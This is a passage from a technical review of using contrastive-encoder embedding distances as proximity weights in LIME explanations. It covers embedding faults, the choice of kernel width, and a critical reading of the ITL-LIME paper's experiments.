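Neither property fixes the distance between two inputs that are not partners. Wang and Liu point out that exchanging the embeddings of two photographs, along with those of their altered copies, leaves the loss unchanged. An encoder could therefore place a photograph of a dog near another dog or near a lorry with the same loss. Trained encoders do tend to group similar photographs, which Wang and Liu attribute to heavy alteration of the images and to the abilities of convolutional networks. The lack of constraint on these distances is consistent with the formula for the ideal encoder, which ranks inputs by how often the procedure pairs them, because most photographs are practically never paired with each other.

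Uniformity also makes large distances harder to tell apart. On a sphere in 128 dimensions, two random points have a cosine similarity near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so about 95% of distances fall between 1.29 and 1.53. Distances crowd together in the same way in tables with many columns. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) includes a proof that the average similarity among n different inputs cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), so training cannot fix the crowding by pushing all the points further apart.

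*The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee but assumes more. It supposes that hidden variables, spread evenly over a sphere, generate the data, and proves that an encoder that minimises the loss recovers the distances between those variables if the positive pairs are diverse enough. It separately analyses what happens when they are not. It is hard to check whether real pairs are diverse enough without knowing the hidden variables. The distances also depend on the choice of loss. *From Plato to Aristotle* compared networks trained with InfoNCE and with the spectral loss, another contrastive objective, and found that even the order of distances differed between them. This is a problem for proximity weights because changing the kernel width can rescale distances but cannot reorder them.

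### Known faults of embedding distances

In **dimensional collapse**, an embedding varies in fewer directions than it has coordinates. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet and found that its 128-dimensional output did not vary in several directions. They traced this to two causes in simple linear networks. If the alterations vary an input more in some direction than the data do, training shrinks the encoder's weights in that direction towards zero. In networks with more than one layer, collapse can happen even with mild alterations, because the weights for weaker directions grow much more slowly than the rest. Inputs that differ only in a collapsed direction have a distance of almost zero, even if the black box's outputs for them are different.

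**Crowding.** Text encoders often place their embeddings in a narrow cone, called anisotropy, so even unrelated sentences have high cosine similarity. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six text encoders on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. People rated 24.5% of the pairs 0.8 or higher. The cosine reached 0.8 for 17.5% of pairs with all-mpnet-base-v2 and for 84.5% with gte-base. Among pairs with a cosine near 0.8, the average human rating was 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another.

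The six encoders ordered the pairs almost equally well, and their rank correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.81 to 0.86. Crowding is therefore mostly a problem of scale, and Tacheny corrects it with an increasing function fitted to human ratings. Any two of the encoders still put between 8% and 15% of comparisons in opposite orders.

Contrastive training usually reduces crowding, as *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) notes, though a more even spread does not help with every task. In the Llama language models that *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) examined, unsupervised contrastive training reduced crowding, but supervised contrastive training increased it. The supervised models still generally did best on the paper's tests of word meaning. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) adds that some conclusions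 about crowding are based on unreliable measures of it.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings. Under one common training method, multiplying a coordinate by some factor in every item's embedding and dividing it by the same factor in every user's changes the cosines between items but not the predictions or the training loss. For example, two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate of both items changes their cosine to 0.8, and dividing that coordinate by three changes it to −0.8. Steck and colleagues proved this only for linear models, but expect similar or larger problems in deep ones.

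Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replied that the problem comes from measuring something that training did not control. Contrastive methods scale embeddings to length 1 inside the loss, so stretching a coordinate would change the loss, which removes the ambiguity. Scaling them only after training does not remove it. Bouhsine also shows that 1 minus the cosine similarity of two length-1 embeddings is half their squared straight-line distance, so both measures rank neighbours identically.

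Bouhsine's defence applies to z, the output of the projection head, because the loss is computed from z. But SimCLR and SCARF discard the head after training and keep the encoder's output, h. *ITL-LIME* (Raza, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows SCARF and computes proximity weights from distances in h. The ambiguity can return there, because doubling one coordinate of h and halving the head's weights on it changes the distances in h but leaves z and the loss unchanged.

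There are still good reasons to prefer h. Chen and colleagues found that a linear classifier was more than ten percentage points more accurate with h than with z. They also trained small networks to detect how an image had been altered. A network given h identified the image's rotation 67.6% of the time, while one given z did so only 25.6% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) argues that a good head should filter out whatever the contrastive task does not need. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that dimensional collapse appears after the head but not before it. In *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (2024), Xue, Gan and colleagues found that earlier layers weight features more equally, while later layers specialise.

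These results mostly concern what information h contains, which a distance uses differently from a classifier. A linear classifier can learn to ignore a useless coordinate or amplify a faint one, while a straight-line distance uses every coordinate at its existing scale. Even for classification, *Guillotine Regularization* (2022) shows that the advantage of h shrinks, and can reverse, when the training pairs suit the later task well. It is therefore sensible to test both layers for proximity weights.

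### Older metric learning

Researchers were learning distances from data long before SimCLR. Neighbourhood components analysis, which Jacob Goldberger and colleagues published in 2004, learns a matrix A that transforms each row x into Ax. It then defines the probability that row i picks row j as its neighbour:

p_ij = exp(−‖Ax_i − Ax_j‖²) / Σ_k exp(−‖Ax_i − Ax_k‖²)

where the sum runs over all rows except i. Training adjusts A to make rows pick neighbours with the same label as often as possible.

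The formula closely resembles InfoNCE, and would be the same expression with a temperature of 0.5 if the transformed rows had length 1. Unlike InfoNCE, neighbourhood components analysis needs labels to define its pairs, and its encoder is a single matrix, so it learns a Mahalanobis distance fitted to the labels instead of to the covariance of the data.

Labels let the method give less weight to columns that don't help predict the class. In the earlier table with 98 irrelevant columns, it could in principle learn a distance based on the two that matter, whereas SCARF has no labels from which to learn which columns matter. A matrix is also easier to inspect than a deep network, since its entries show how much each column affects the distance. But one matrix applies the same distance everywhere. In the loan example, where debt raises the output for applicants with high incomes and lowers it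 for everyone else, no single matrix can make a change in income count for more among applicants with high debt. A deep encoder could represent that difference, but only if its training pairs reflected it.

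## Turning embedding distances into weights

An encoder can replace LIME's distance function while the rest of the method stays as it is:

1. Generate neighbours of the instance x as LIME does, and query the black box for f(z) at each one.
2. Pass x and every neighbour through the encoder e in their original form, as full rows, texts or pictures.
3. Compute D(x, z), which is either the straight-line distance between e(x) and e(z) or 1 minus their cosine similarity.
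4. Turn the distance into a weight with the kernel, exp(−D²/(2σ²)).
5. Fit the surrogate to the readable features z′ by weighted least squares.

The embedding sets only the weights, so the coefficients stay readable. Computing the weights takes one extra pass through the encoder per neighbour and no extra queries to the black box. However, a fault in the encoder can change the coefficients without any visible sign in the explanation.

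ALIME, the 2019 method that uses an autoencoder, differs from this recipe at step 4. Tan and colleagues give its weight as exp(−‖AE(x) − AE(z)‖₁), where AE is the autoencoder and the double bars mean the sum of absolute differences between the two outputs. This formula has no kernel width, so the scale of the autoencoder's outputs determines the size of the neighbourhood. If retraining doubled the outputs, the neighbourhood would shrink.

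### A worked example

Suppose a black box computes a score from a number a and a group, which is 0 or 1:

f = 0.5 + 0.3a in group 0

f = 0.5 − 0.3a in group 1

The instance has a = 0 and belongs to group 0, so the true local slope for a is 0.3. There are four neighbours: two in group 0 with a = 2 and a = −2, and two in group 1 with a = 1 and a = −1. The surrogate is linear in a and the group, with no penalty. Because the neighbours are symmetric around a = 0, the group's coefficient is zero and the slope for a is

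0.3 · (4u − v) / (4u + v)

where u is the weight of each neighbour in group 0 and v is the weight of each neighbour in group 1.

With raw distances, the group 0 neighbours are 2 away and the group 1 neighbours are √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 away. At σ = 1 the weights are u = exp(−2) = 0.135 and v = exp(−1) = 0.368, so the slope is 0.3 · (0.541 − 0.368) / (0.541 + 0.368) = 0.06. The effect of a almost vanishes because the nearest neighbours come from the group where that effect is reversed.

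The table compares this result with two invented encoders. One places group 1 at a distance of 3, and the other ignores the group and measures only the difference in a. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the equivalent number of equally weighted neighbours, which would be 4 here if all the weights were equal.

| Distance | To group 0 | To group 1 | u | v | Effective sample size | Slope for a |
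|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2 | 1.41 | 0.135 | 0.368 | 3.3 | 0.06 |
| Encoder that separates the groups | 2 | 3 | 0.135 | 0.011 | 2.3 | 0.29 |
| Encoder that ignores the group | 2 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.607 | 2.9 | −0.02 |

The separating encoder comes closest to 0.3 even though it has the smallest effective sample size, so more effective neighbours do not help if they are the wrong ones. The encoder that ignores the group gets the sign wrong. A contrastive encoder's training pairs determine which of the two it resembles.

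Adjusting σ doesn't fix the problem with the raw distance. The slope rises towards 0.18 as σ grows and the weights become equal, and falls towards −0.3 as σ shrinks. At σ = 0.5 it is already −0.26. People usually narrow the kernel to make an explanation more local, but here a narrower kernel makes the explanation worse.

### Resetting the width

The kernel width is in the same units as the distance, so a width chosen for one distance does not carry over to another. LIME's image software combines a width of 0.25 with the cosine distance between lists of ones and zeros, which never exceeds 1. Tan and colleagues kept that width but used the straight-line distance, which the original LIME paper suggests for images. For a picture with 10 of its 20 patches hidden, that distance is √10, or about 3.16. Their version of the kernel, which omits the factor of 2, gives this picture a weight of about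 10⁻⁷⁰, whereas with the cosine distance it would have given 0.25. They found that two LIME runs on the same image overlapped by less than 0.4, but because they used this set-up, the result is weak evidence about the software's defaults.

LIME's default kernel width can be too large or too small for distances between embeddings. If an encoder's embeddings have length 1, no two are more than 2 apart. The default width for a ten-column table, 2.37, would then give every neighbour a weight of at least 0.70. But if the embeddings are typically 10 apart, the same width gives a typical weight of about 0.0001.

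Even switching between two text encoders can substantially change the weights. At a width of 0.25, any two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more get a weight of at least 0.73. In Tacheny's comparison, most of the sentence pairs would get a weight that high with one encoder, but less than a fifth would with another.

The width can be reset to a multiple of the median distance, so that rescaling the embeddings doesn't change the weights. Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, tried this with ordinary LIME on simulated data. The output was 1 only if two columns were both above −1/3, so the first column had no effect when the second was −1/3 or lower. They tried widths from 0.2 to 3.2 times the median distance between rows, and the smaller widths showed this dependence more clearly. They could tell which widths were better only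 because they knew the rule, and they note that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing a width on real data.

Setting σ to the median distance corrects for the scale of the distances but not their spread. Distances between random embeddings of length 1, for instance, are still close to one another. In 128 dimensions, with σ at the median of 1.41, about 95% of the weights fall between 0.56 and 0.66, so the weighting is nearly uniform.

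Matching the effective sample size deals with both problems. This means computing it for the old distance at its chosen width, then adjusting σ for the new distance until the two sizes agree. The effective sample size never falls as σ rises, so a simple search finds the match without querying the black box.

In the worked example, matching the raw distance's 3.3 requires a width of 1.58 for the separating encoder and 1.22 for the one that ignores the group. Their slopes become 0.25 and 0.06. The second now equals the raw-distance slope, because both distances put group 1 nearer and, after matching, give it the same share of the weight. The earlier difference between 0.06 and −0.02 therefore came only from the widths. The separating encoder keeps most of its advantage because it changes the order of the neighbours.

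The old width may have been a poor choice. LIME's default for a ten-column table gives 5,000 neighbours an effective sample size of about 4,920, so the weighting is barely local. The width of 0.67 that would correct the sign in the earlier loan example gives about 260. It is safer to compare distances at several effective sample sizes, including some well below the default's.

The other complication is that LIME's ridge penalty has a fixed size. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the effective sample size unchanged but changes the penalty's strength relative to the fitting error. For the crowded embeddings above, halving the effective sample size means reducing σ to about 0.33. The 5,000 weights then sum to roughly 0.6, and the default penalty of 1 would shrink most coefficients close to zero. Rescaling the weights to their old total, or dropping the penalty, avoids this.

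### What changing the width does to LIME

LIME reduces to simpler methods at extreme kernel widths. Lin and colleagues considered a version without a penalty, fitted to every combination of present and missing parts. With a very wide kernel, a part's coefficient is its Banzhaf value, the average change in the output when that part is added, over all combinations of the other parts. With a very narrow kernel, the coefficient is the leave-one-out effect, the drop in the output when only that part is missing. The wide-kernel result follows from an older theorem. Lin and colleagues argued for the narrow-kernel result and checked it numerically, but did not prove it.

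For the earlier tree model and its review, "the film was not very good", leave-one-out gives −1 to "not" and 0 to "good", while the Banzhaf values are −0.5 and 0.5. With LIME's default weights, each word's coefficient lies between its leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

Lin and colleagues also found that, with 10 to 25 features, LIME's defaults are almost indistinguishable from the Banzhaf value. This overstates the similarity for text, because they took the default σ² to be 25. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the software multiplies the text distance by 100, so its default width of 25 corresponds to 0.25, and the real weights are much less uniform than Lin and colleagues assumed.

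As the kernel width grows, all the weights approach 1, whichever distance is used. At a large width, an encoder and a simple count will therefore give similar results, however good the encoder is. As the width shrinks, the results depend on the distance. With an encoder, the nearest copy of the review might be one that is missing both "the" and "was", while every copy without "not" has almost no weight. The coefficient for "not" would then depend on very little data.

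Between the extremes, changing the width can change even the sign of a coefficient. When Mardaoui and Garreau varied the width for one text, the coefficient for the word "came" was negative at widths near 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They knew of no principled way to choose between such widths. *Regional Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that, on a table of 1,000 German credit records with 20 features, a slight change in width could change LIME's coefficients a great deal. Stadler and colleagues advise a small width when the black box is highly nonlinear, but add that this advice is hard to apply when the black box's shape is unknown.

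A small width can also cause problems by reducing every coefficient to zero. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest trained on wine data, and every coefficient was zero at a width of 0.1. They attributed this to the weights, which were almost entirely on the instance itself, so the surrogate was fitted with almost no information from other points. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features.

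In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) found the opposite pattern, with R² highest at small widths and falling as the width grew. The ridge penalty probably explains the disagreement. Visani and colleagues showed that LIME's default penalty distorts the fit when the weights are tiny, and recommend leaving it out. Without a penalty, tiny weights on the other neighbours can still determine a slope, because only their relative sizes matter.

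Stability, by contrast, improved in their tests as the width grew. OptiLIME therefore searches for the largest width that meets a minimum R² set by the user. Visani and colleagues used a minimum of 0.9 to explain a boosted-tree model of death risk, trained on a health survey of 14,407 people. The search took 123 seconds for one person and 147 for another, and it chose a smaller width for the second, probably because the model was less linear around that person. Their kernel divides the squared distance by the width, not by 2σ² as here, so a width of 0.3 in OptiLIME corresponds to σ = 0.39.

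Since R² has no units, the same target could set the width for an embedding distance. But a surrogate can reach a high R² by fitting the wrong neighbours. In the worked example, with R² computed using the proximity weights, the largest width that reaches 0.9 with the raw distance is about 0.45, while the separating encoder reaches 0.9 at about 1.05. The slopes at these widths are −0.28 and +0.28 respectively, so one surrogate has the wrong sign even though both fit their own neighbourhoods equally well.

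The best width can also differ between instances. When Gaudel and colleagues used their own method, described below, to explain a deep network's classifications of three time series, R² peaked at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. For a logistic regression, the same widths were best for every instance. Knab and colleagues list one method that adapts the kernel while fitting the surrogate and another, ExplainExplore, that lets the user adjust it during the explanation.

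Statisticians have long had to choose a similar width in kernel regression, which predicts a value by averaging nearby data points. According to *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025), they usually choose it by cross-validation, testing each candidate on held-out data, and some methods adapt it to each query point by balancing estimates of bias and variance. LIME can't simply borrow cross-validation, because held-out records don't contain the local slope it has to estimate. They contain observed values, which kernel regression is meant to predict, but LIME can already get the black box's output by querying it.

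### When no neighbour is close

Tan and colleagues object more fundamentally that LIME's copies of a photograph are rarely close to it, and weights cannot make distant copies local. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) reports that the problem grows with the number of patches. When the number rose from 50 to 200, the black box's outputs varied less from copy to copy and the explanations became more confused.

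Tan and colleagues instead build locality into the sampling. One version, GLIME-Binomial, draws image copies in proportion to their weights by keeping each patch with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), which is 73% at σ = 1. They report stable explanations from only 200 to 400 copies at σ = 0.25, where ordinary LIME was still unstable after 2,000. But by their formula, a given patch is hidden only about once in nine million draws at σ = 0.25. Nearly all the copies would be identical to the original image, so stability at that setting may mean very little.

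Their other samplers add continuous noise around the instance and can produce inputs that LIME never would. S-LIME similarly adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to tabular instances. For images, it fades each patch partway to black, by a random amount up to σ. It weights all neighbours equally. If the black box is smooth, the coefficients approach its gradient rather than zero as σ shrinks.

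Gaudel and colleagues compared S-LIME with LIME, choosing the width that gave each the best average R².

| Data | Black box | S-LIME R² | LIME R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | AlexNet, a deep network | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Diabetes records | Small neural network | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Compas criminal records | Small neural network | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Diabetes records | Random forest | 0.62 | 0.58 |
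| Compas criminal records | Decision tree | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The two methods generate different neighbours, so part of the gain in R² may come from an easier set of inputs. A second test avoids this problem by checking whether the explanation finds the features that an interpretable model uses. For a logistic regression on the Compas data, S-LIME found all of them and LIME found 52%. For a decision tree on the same data, S-LIME found 66% and LIME found 65%.

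S-LIME gains little on trees because a tree's output is constant within each box of inputs. A small enough neighbourhood lies inside a single box, where every slope is zero. S-LIME has no version for text because it needs inputs that can change by arbitrarily small amounts, and a word can't be partly deleted.

These limits suggest that an encoder's distances could be useful for trees, text and categorical columns, which need larger steps. With larger steps, the choice of which neighbours count can change the explanation. If all the neighbours are so close that the black box is nearly linear among them, almost any weights give the same coefficients and the encoder makes no difference.

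Another reply to Tan and colleagues' objection is to use real records as neighbours, which avoids impossible combinations. DLIME, a 2019 method, groups the training data into clusters, selects the cluster that best matches the instance, and fits the surrogate to its members. No step is random, so it gives the same explanation every time. However, Visani and colleagues warn that the surrogate may be a poor approximation in regions with few training records. The nearest real record may also be far from the instance, and changing the sampling scale cannot bring it closer, so the surrogate still depends on how the method weights those records. ITL-LIME combines real records with weights from a contrastive encoder.

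## ITL-LIME: contrastive weights tested on health and student records

Raza and colleagues presented ITL-LIME at the CIKM conference in November 2025. They designed it for black-box models trained on only a few hundred records, as can happen in medicine when privacy rules limit sharing. ITL-LIME combines real records from the small dataset (the target) with real records from a larger dataset on the same subject (the source). A contrastive encoder then sets the weight of each record. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the encoder's weights with LIME's default weights and kept the rest of the method unchanged. This is the most direct test of contrastive weighting available.

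### How it builds a neighbourhood

ITL-LIME explains an instance x from the target in six steps:

1. Divide the source records into K clusters with K-medoids, an algorithm that represents each cluster by one of its own members, the medoid. The clustering ignores the labels.
2. Find the nearest medoid that has the same label as x, and take the records in its cluster.
3. Add the target records nearest to x.
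4. Train a SCARF encoder on this combined set.
5. Weight every record by its embedding distance from x, using the exponential kernel.
6. Query the black box for each record, and fit a linear surrogate by weighted regression.

ITL-LIME runs the clustering once but trains a new encoder for each instance, so 40 explanations take 40 training runs. Each encoder has four layers of 256 units, or about 200,000 parameters for a table with ten columns. Raza and colleagues train it in batches of 64 with a temperature of 1 and a corruption rate of 0.6.

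The neighbours are all real records, but the black box learned only from target records. In one test, a model trained on patients in Guam classifies patients from the US mainland, and some of its predictions may be poor extrapolations.

Real records also keep the correlations between columns, which makes it harder to tell which column the model uses. Suppose a model relies only on blood glucose, and HbA1c, a longer-term measure of blood sugar, rises and falls with glucose among the neighbours. A surrogate based on HbA1c will then match the model's predictions almost as well as one based on glucose. LIME avoids this problem by varying each column independently.

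The size of the neighbourhoods is unclear. Raza and colleagues used 15 clusters, so the average cluster has about 6,450 records in the diabetes data and 760 in the student data. They set the number of target neighbours to 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the number of source records. For an average diabetes cluster, even the smallest setting would require more than 3,200 target neighbours, but the two diabetes targets have only 763 and 523 records. Either the chosen clusters must have been much smaller than average, or the method used only some of their records, which the published algorithm does not mention. For an average student cluster, the smallest setting would select about 380 neighbours from a target of 650 records. More than half the target would count as "near", so only the weights could make the explanation local.

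### Data and competing methods

The diabetes data have ten features. The source is 96,738 patients from the US mainland, and the targets are 763 patients from the Virgin Islands and 523 from Guam. The student data have 16 features and record whether each student has depression. The source is 11,440 students in western India, and the targets are 650 in the east and 625 in the south.

Raza and colleagues describe the diabetes data as health records from 2015 to 2020 and cite a dataset on Kaggle, a website where anyone can share data. A copy of the dataset's description, Baselight's *Comprehensive Diabetes Clinical Dataset(100k Rows)*, lists columns for year and location but has no information about who collected the records or how. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) could not verify the authenticity of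 two popular Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, which 125 studies of prediction models had used. Kaggle hosts several diabetes datasets, so the one they examined may not be the one Raza and colleagues used.

Doubtful records would weaken the case for transfer. If someone had assigned the locations at random, the mainland records would be more data from the same population, and the experiment would be weak evidence about borrowing from a different one. Doubtful records would not invalidate the fidelity scores, because a surrogate can also imitate a model trained on invented patients.

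For each target, Raza and colleagues trained two black boxes: a support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel, and a neural network with four hidden layers. They explained 40 randomly chosen instances per target and compared ITL-LIME with ordinary LIME and five variants:

- BayLIME adds prior knowledge to the fit by Bayesian methods.
- S-LIME uses a statistical test to decide how many neighbours to draw. It is a 2021 method, unrelated to the S-LIME of Gaudel and colleagues.
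- US-LIME draws neighbours close to both the instance and the black box's decision boundary.
- ALIME weights its neighbours with an autoencoder.
- DLIME fits a linear regression to one cluster of real records.

DLIME is the method most similar to ITL-LIME. Zafar and Khan (2019) applied it to three medical tables and got two clusters on each, so a "neighbourhood" was one of only two groups in the table. Their algorithm also computes each cluster member's raw distance from the instance, but it is unclear how the regression uses this distance.

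Zafar and Khan tested stability by explaining one patient from each table ten times. DLIME chose the same features every time, while LIME's selections differed by 9% to 58% on average, depending on the table and the black-box model. Zafar and Khan reported no fidelity scores. They warned that too few records could produce poor clusters, and Raza and colleagues cite this weakness as a reason to borrow source records.

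### Results against the other methods

Raza and colleagues measure fidelity by treating the black box's predicted class as the correct answer and scoring the surrogate as a classifier. One score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of records that both models call positive, FP the number that only the surrogate calls positive, and FN the number that only the black box calls positive. The other is AUC, the probability that the surrogate gives a higher output to a random record from the black box's positive class than to one from its negative class. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the best possible value of either score is 1.

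Both scores ignore how confident the black box is, so probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 count the same. F1 also depends on the surrogate's intercept. Suppose the surrogate outputs 0.45 for every positive record and 0.10 for every negative one. Its AUC is 1, but with a cut-off of 0.5 its F1 is 0. Adding 0.1 to the intercept raises F1 to 1 without changing the coefficients that make up the explanation. The intercept doesn't affect AUC, so AUC is the better guide to whether the coefficients are right.

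ITL-LIME had the highest F1 for every target and black box.

| Target | Black box | LIME | Best other method | ITL-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virgin Islands | SVM | 0.606 | 0.661 (DLIME) | 0.692 |
| Virgin Islands | Network | 0.573 | 0.667 (DLIME) | 0.682 |
| Guam | SVM | 0.576 | 0.648 (DLIME) | 0.696 |
| Guam | Network | 0.564 | 0.652 (BayLIME) | 0.662 |
| Eastern India | SVM | 0.743 | 0.836 (US-LIME) | 0.881 |
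| Eastern India | Network | 0.751 | 0.837 (ALIME) | 0.896 |
| Southern India | SVM | 0.806 | 0.848 (DLIME) | 0.894 |
| Southern India | Network | 0.769 | 0.837 (DLIME) | 0.873 |

It also had the highest AUC in all eight cases, between 0.889 and 0.918, compared with 0.750 to 0.809 for LIME. It beat the next-best method by 0.018 to 0.051. In six cases that method was ALIME, which also uses a learned distance.

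Raza and colleagues don't specify which records they used to compare each surrogate with the black box, so some methods may have had neighbours that were easier to fit.

Raza and colleagues also compared the surrogates' predictions with the true labels, and ITL-LIME again did best in every case. For the SVM on the Virgin Islands data, for example, ITL-LIME's F1 was 0.513 and LIME's was 0.418. A faithful surrogate should repeat the black box's mistakes, so this comparison does not test fidelity. They give no accuracy figures for the black boxes, so readers cannot tell how many mistakes the black boxes made.

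To test stability, they explained each instance five times and compared the sets of top three features. They measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so it could only be 1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0. ITL-LIME averaged 1 in all eight cases, and LIME averaged between 0.787 and 0.917. If every disagreement involved a single feature, LIME's lowest average would mean that 43% of comparisons disagreed.

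Raza and colleagues attribute the stability partly to the encoder, which gives less weight to less relevant records. But DLIME also scored 1 in all eight cases without an encoder, and BayLIME did so in six despite drawing its neighbours at random. Training an encoder adds randomness, since both the initial network and the corrupted values are random. The researchers may have fixed the random seed or reused each encoder. If the encoders did differ between runs, the top three features still never changed, which would suggest that the ranking depends little on the exact weights.

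The robustness test added a little noise to the numeric columns and drew new values for the categorical ones. The score is the largest change in the explanation divided by the change in the input, so lower is better. ITL-LIME scored between 0.705 and 0.817, and LIME between 0.876 and 1.275. The best other method was always within 0.09 of ITL-LIME. A method can also lower this score just by producing smaller coefficients, which happens with a ridge penalty when the proximity weights are tiny.

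### The ablation

None of these comparisons isolates the encoder's effect, because ITL-LIME differs from the other methods in its neighbours as well as its weights. Raza and colleagues therefore tested two reduced versions on the Guam and eastern India data, one with all the records but LIME's default weights, and one with the encoder but no source records. They measured only fidelity for these versions, so the encoder's effect on stability and robustness is unknown. The table gives averages with standard deviations.

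| Target and black box | Score | Full method | Default weights | No source records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guam, SVM | F1 | 0.696 ± 0.073 | 0.669 ± 0.081 | 0.642 ± 0.058 |
| Guam, network | F1 | 0.662 ± 0.075 | 0.627 ± 0.069 | 0.589 ± 0.029 |
| Eastern India, SVM | F1 | 0.881 ± 0.020 | 0.845 ± 0.109 | 0.811 ± 0.065 |
| Eastern India, network | F1 | 0.896 ± 0.020 | 0.825 ± 0.039 | 0.808 ± 0.044 |
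| Guam, SVM | AUC | 0.912 ± 0.040 | 0.859 ± 0.051 | 0.846 ± 0.036 |
| Guam, network | AUC | 0.907 ± 0.054 | 0.862 ± 0.046 | 0.844 ± 0.010 |
| Eastern India, SVM | AUC | 0.889 ± 0.029 | 0.858 ± 0.055 | 0.842 ± 0.058 |
| Eastern India, network | AUC | 0.918 ± 0.022 | 0.845 ± 0.039 | 0.845 ± 0.043 |

Switching from the encoder's weights to the default weights lowered F1 by 0.027, 0.035, 0.036 and 0.072, and AUC by 0.053, 0.045, 0.032 and 0.073, both in the order of the table. The F1 drops are small compared with the standard deviations, except for the network on the student data.

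The gaps may be meaningful despite the large standard deviations, which probably describe the spread over the 40 instances. If so, the averages are much more certain than the individual scores. If we treat the two versions as independent samples, the F1 gaps are 1.6, 2.2, 2.0 and 10 standard errors, and the AUC gaps are 5.1, 4.0, 3.3 and 10. The first F1 gap could easily be due to chance, but the AUC gaps probably are not. Comparing the versions instance by instance would be a better test, but it would require the individual scores. The standard-error calculation accounts only for the choice of instances. All 40 share one black box, and a black box trained on different records might give different results.

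The standard deviation for the SVM on the student data is 0.020 with the encoder and 0.109 without it. A few instances may have had very poor surrogates under the default weights. If so, the encoder's average gain would come mainly from those instances.

Removing the source records lowered F1 by 0.055, 0.072, 0.070 and 0.089 in the four cases, more than changing the weights did each time. It also lowered AUC more in three cases, and the two AUC losses were equal for the network on the student data. However, the source records are used both to train the encoder and to fit the surrogate, so removing them also leaves an encoder with 200,000 parameters to train on target records alone. An experiment could separate these effects by training the encoder on both sets of records and fitting the surrogate only to the target records.

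The version without source records also shows how well the encoder performs when trained on only a small dataset. Its F1 is listed below with scores from the main experiment.

| Target and black box | LIME | Encoder, no source records | ALIME | DLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guam, SVM | 0.576 | 0.642 | 0.637 | 0.648 |
| Guam, network | 0.564 | 0.589 | 0.642 | 0.634 |
| Eastern India, SVM | 0.743 | 0.811 | 0.824 | 0.820 |
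| Eastern India, network | 0.751 | 0.808 | 0.837 | 0.821 |

The encoder version beats LIME in every case, but LIME uses artificial neighbours, so the improvement may come from using real records. DLIME, which uses real target records without an encoder, beats the encoder version in all four cases, though two of the gaps are below 0.01. ALIME beats the encoder version in three. On AUC, both methods beat it in every case.

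Using the source records without the encoder works somewhat better. With default weights, ITL-LIME beats DLIME's F1 in three of the four cases, and its AUC is about the same as DLIME's on average. Only the full method is clearly ahead of both DLIME and ALIME, so the encoder seems to help most when it has many records to learn from and to choose among. A version with neither the encoder nor the source records would test this by showing what the encoder adds to target records alone, but Raza and colleagues did not include one.

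### What might explain the encoder's gain

Raza and colleagues argue that raw distances are sensitive to differences between the source and target populations, while the encoder learns patterns the two share. Their scores are also consistent with a nearly opposite account, in which the encoder learns to tell the populations apart and places the source records farther away. The target records would then dominate the fit, which could raise fidelity because the black box was trained on them. The share of the total weight given to source records would help decide between the two accounts, but the paper does not report it.

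Kernel width might explain the gain more simply. LIME's default weights are fairly even. If neighbours are normally distributed around the instance, their effective sample size is 89% of the actual number in a ten-column table and 92% in a 16-column one. If the encoder's kernel was effectively narrower, its surrogate was more local, and a narrower kernel on the raw distances might have produced the same gain.

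The paper gives no value for the encoder's kernel width and does not name the distance measure used in the embedding. LIME's formula, 0.75√d, gives a width of 2.37 if d is the number of columns in the diabetes table and 12 if d is the number of coordinates in a 256-dimensional embedding. A record at a distance of 5 would have a weight of 0.11 with the first width and 0.92 with the second. Raza and colleagues link to public code, which may show the width and distance measure they used.

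A fixed width would also be a problem because each instance has its own encoder, and SCARF's loss does not fix the scale of the encoder's output. The number of records an explanation relies on could then vary between patients for reasons unrelated to the patients. Basing the width on each instance's median distance would prevent this.

Even if the width is not responsible, the ablation can't show that the gain comes from contrastive training. Raza and colleagues chose SCARF partly because it had outperformed autoencoders at classification, but they tried no other encoder in ITL-LIME. An autoencoder trained on the same records would be the obvious comparison. An untrained network with random weights would be a useful control, since any gain it produced could not come from training. The Mahalanobis distance would show how much of the gain comes from simple correlations between columns.

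The method's other settings matter at least as much as the encoder. Raza and colleagues varied two of these settings for the network on the eastern India data, where the encoder had made its largest difference (0.072).

| Setting | F1 |
|---|---|
| 11 clusters | 0.818 |
| 15 clusters | 0.896 |
| 21 clusters | 0.769 |
| 25 clusters | 0.747 |
| Half as many target neighbours as source records | 0.826 |
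| 1.5 times as many target neighbours as source records | 0.708 |

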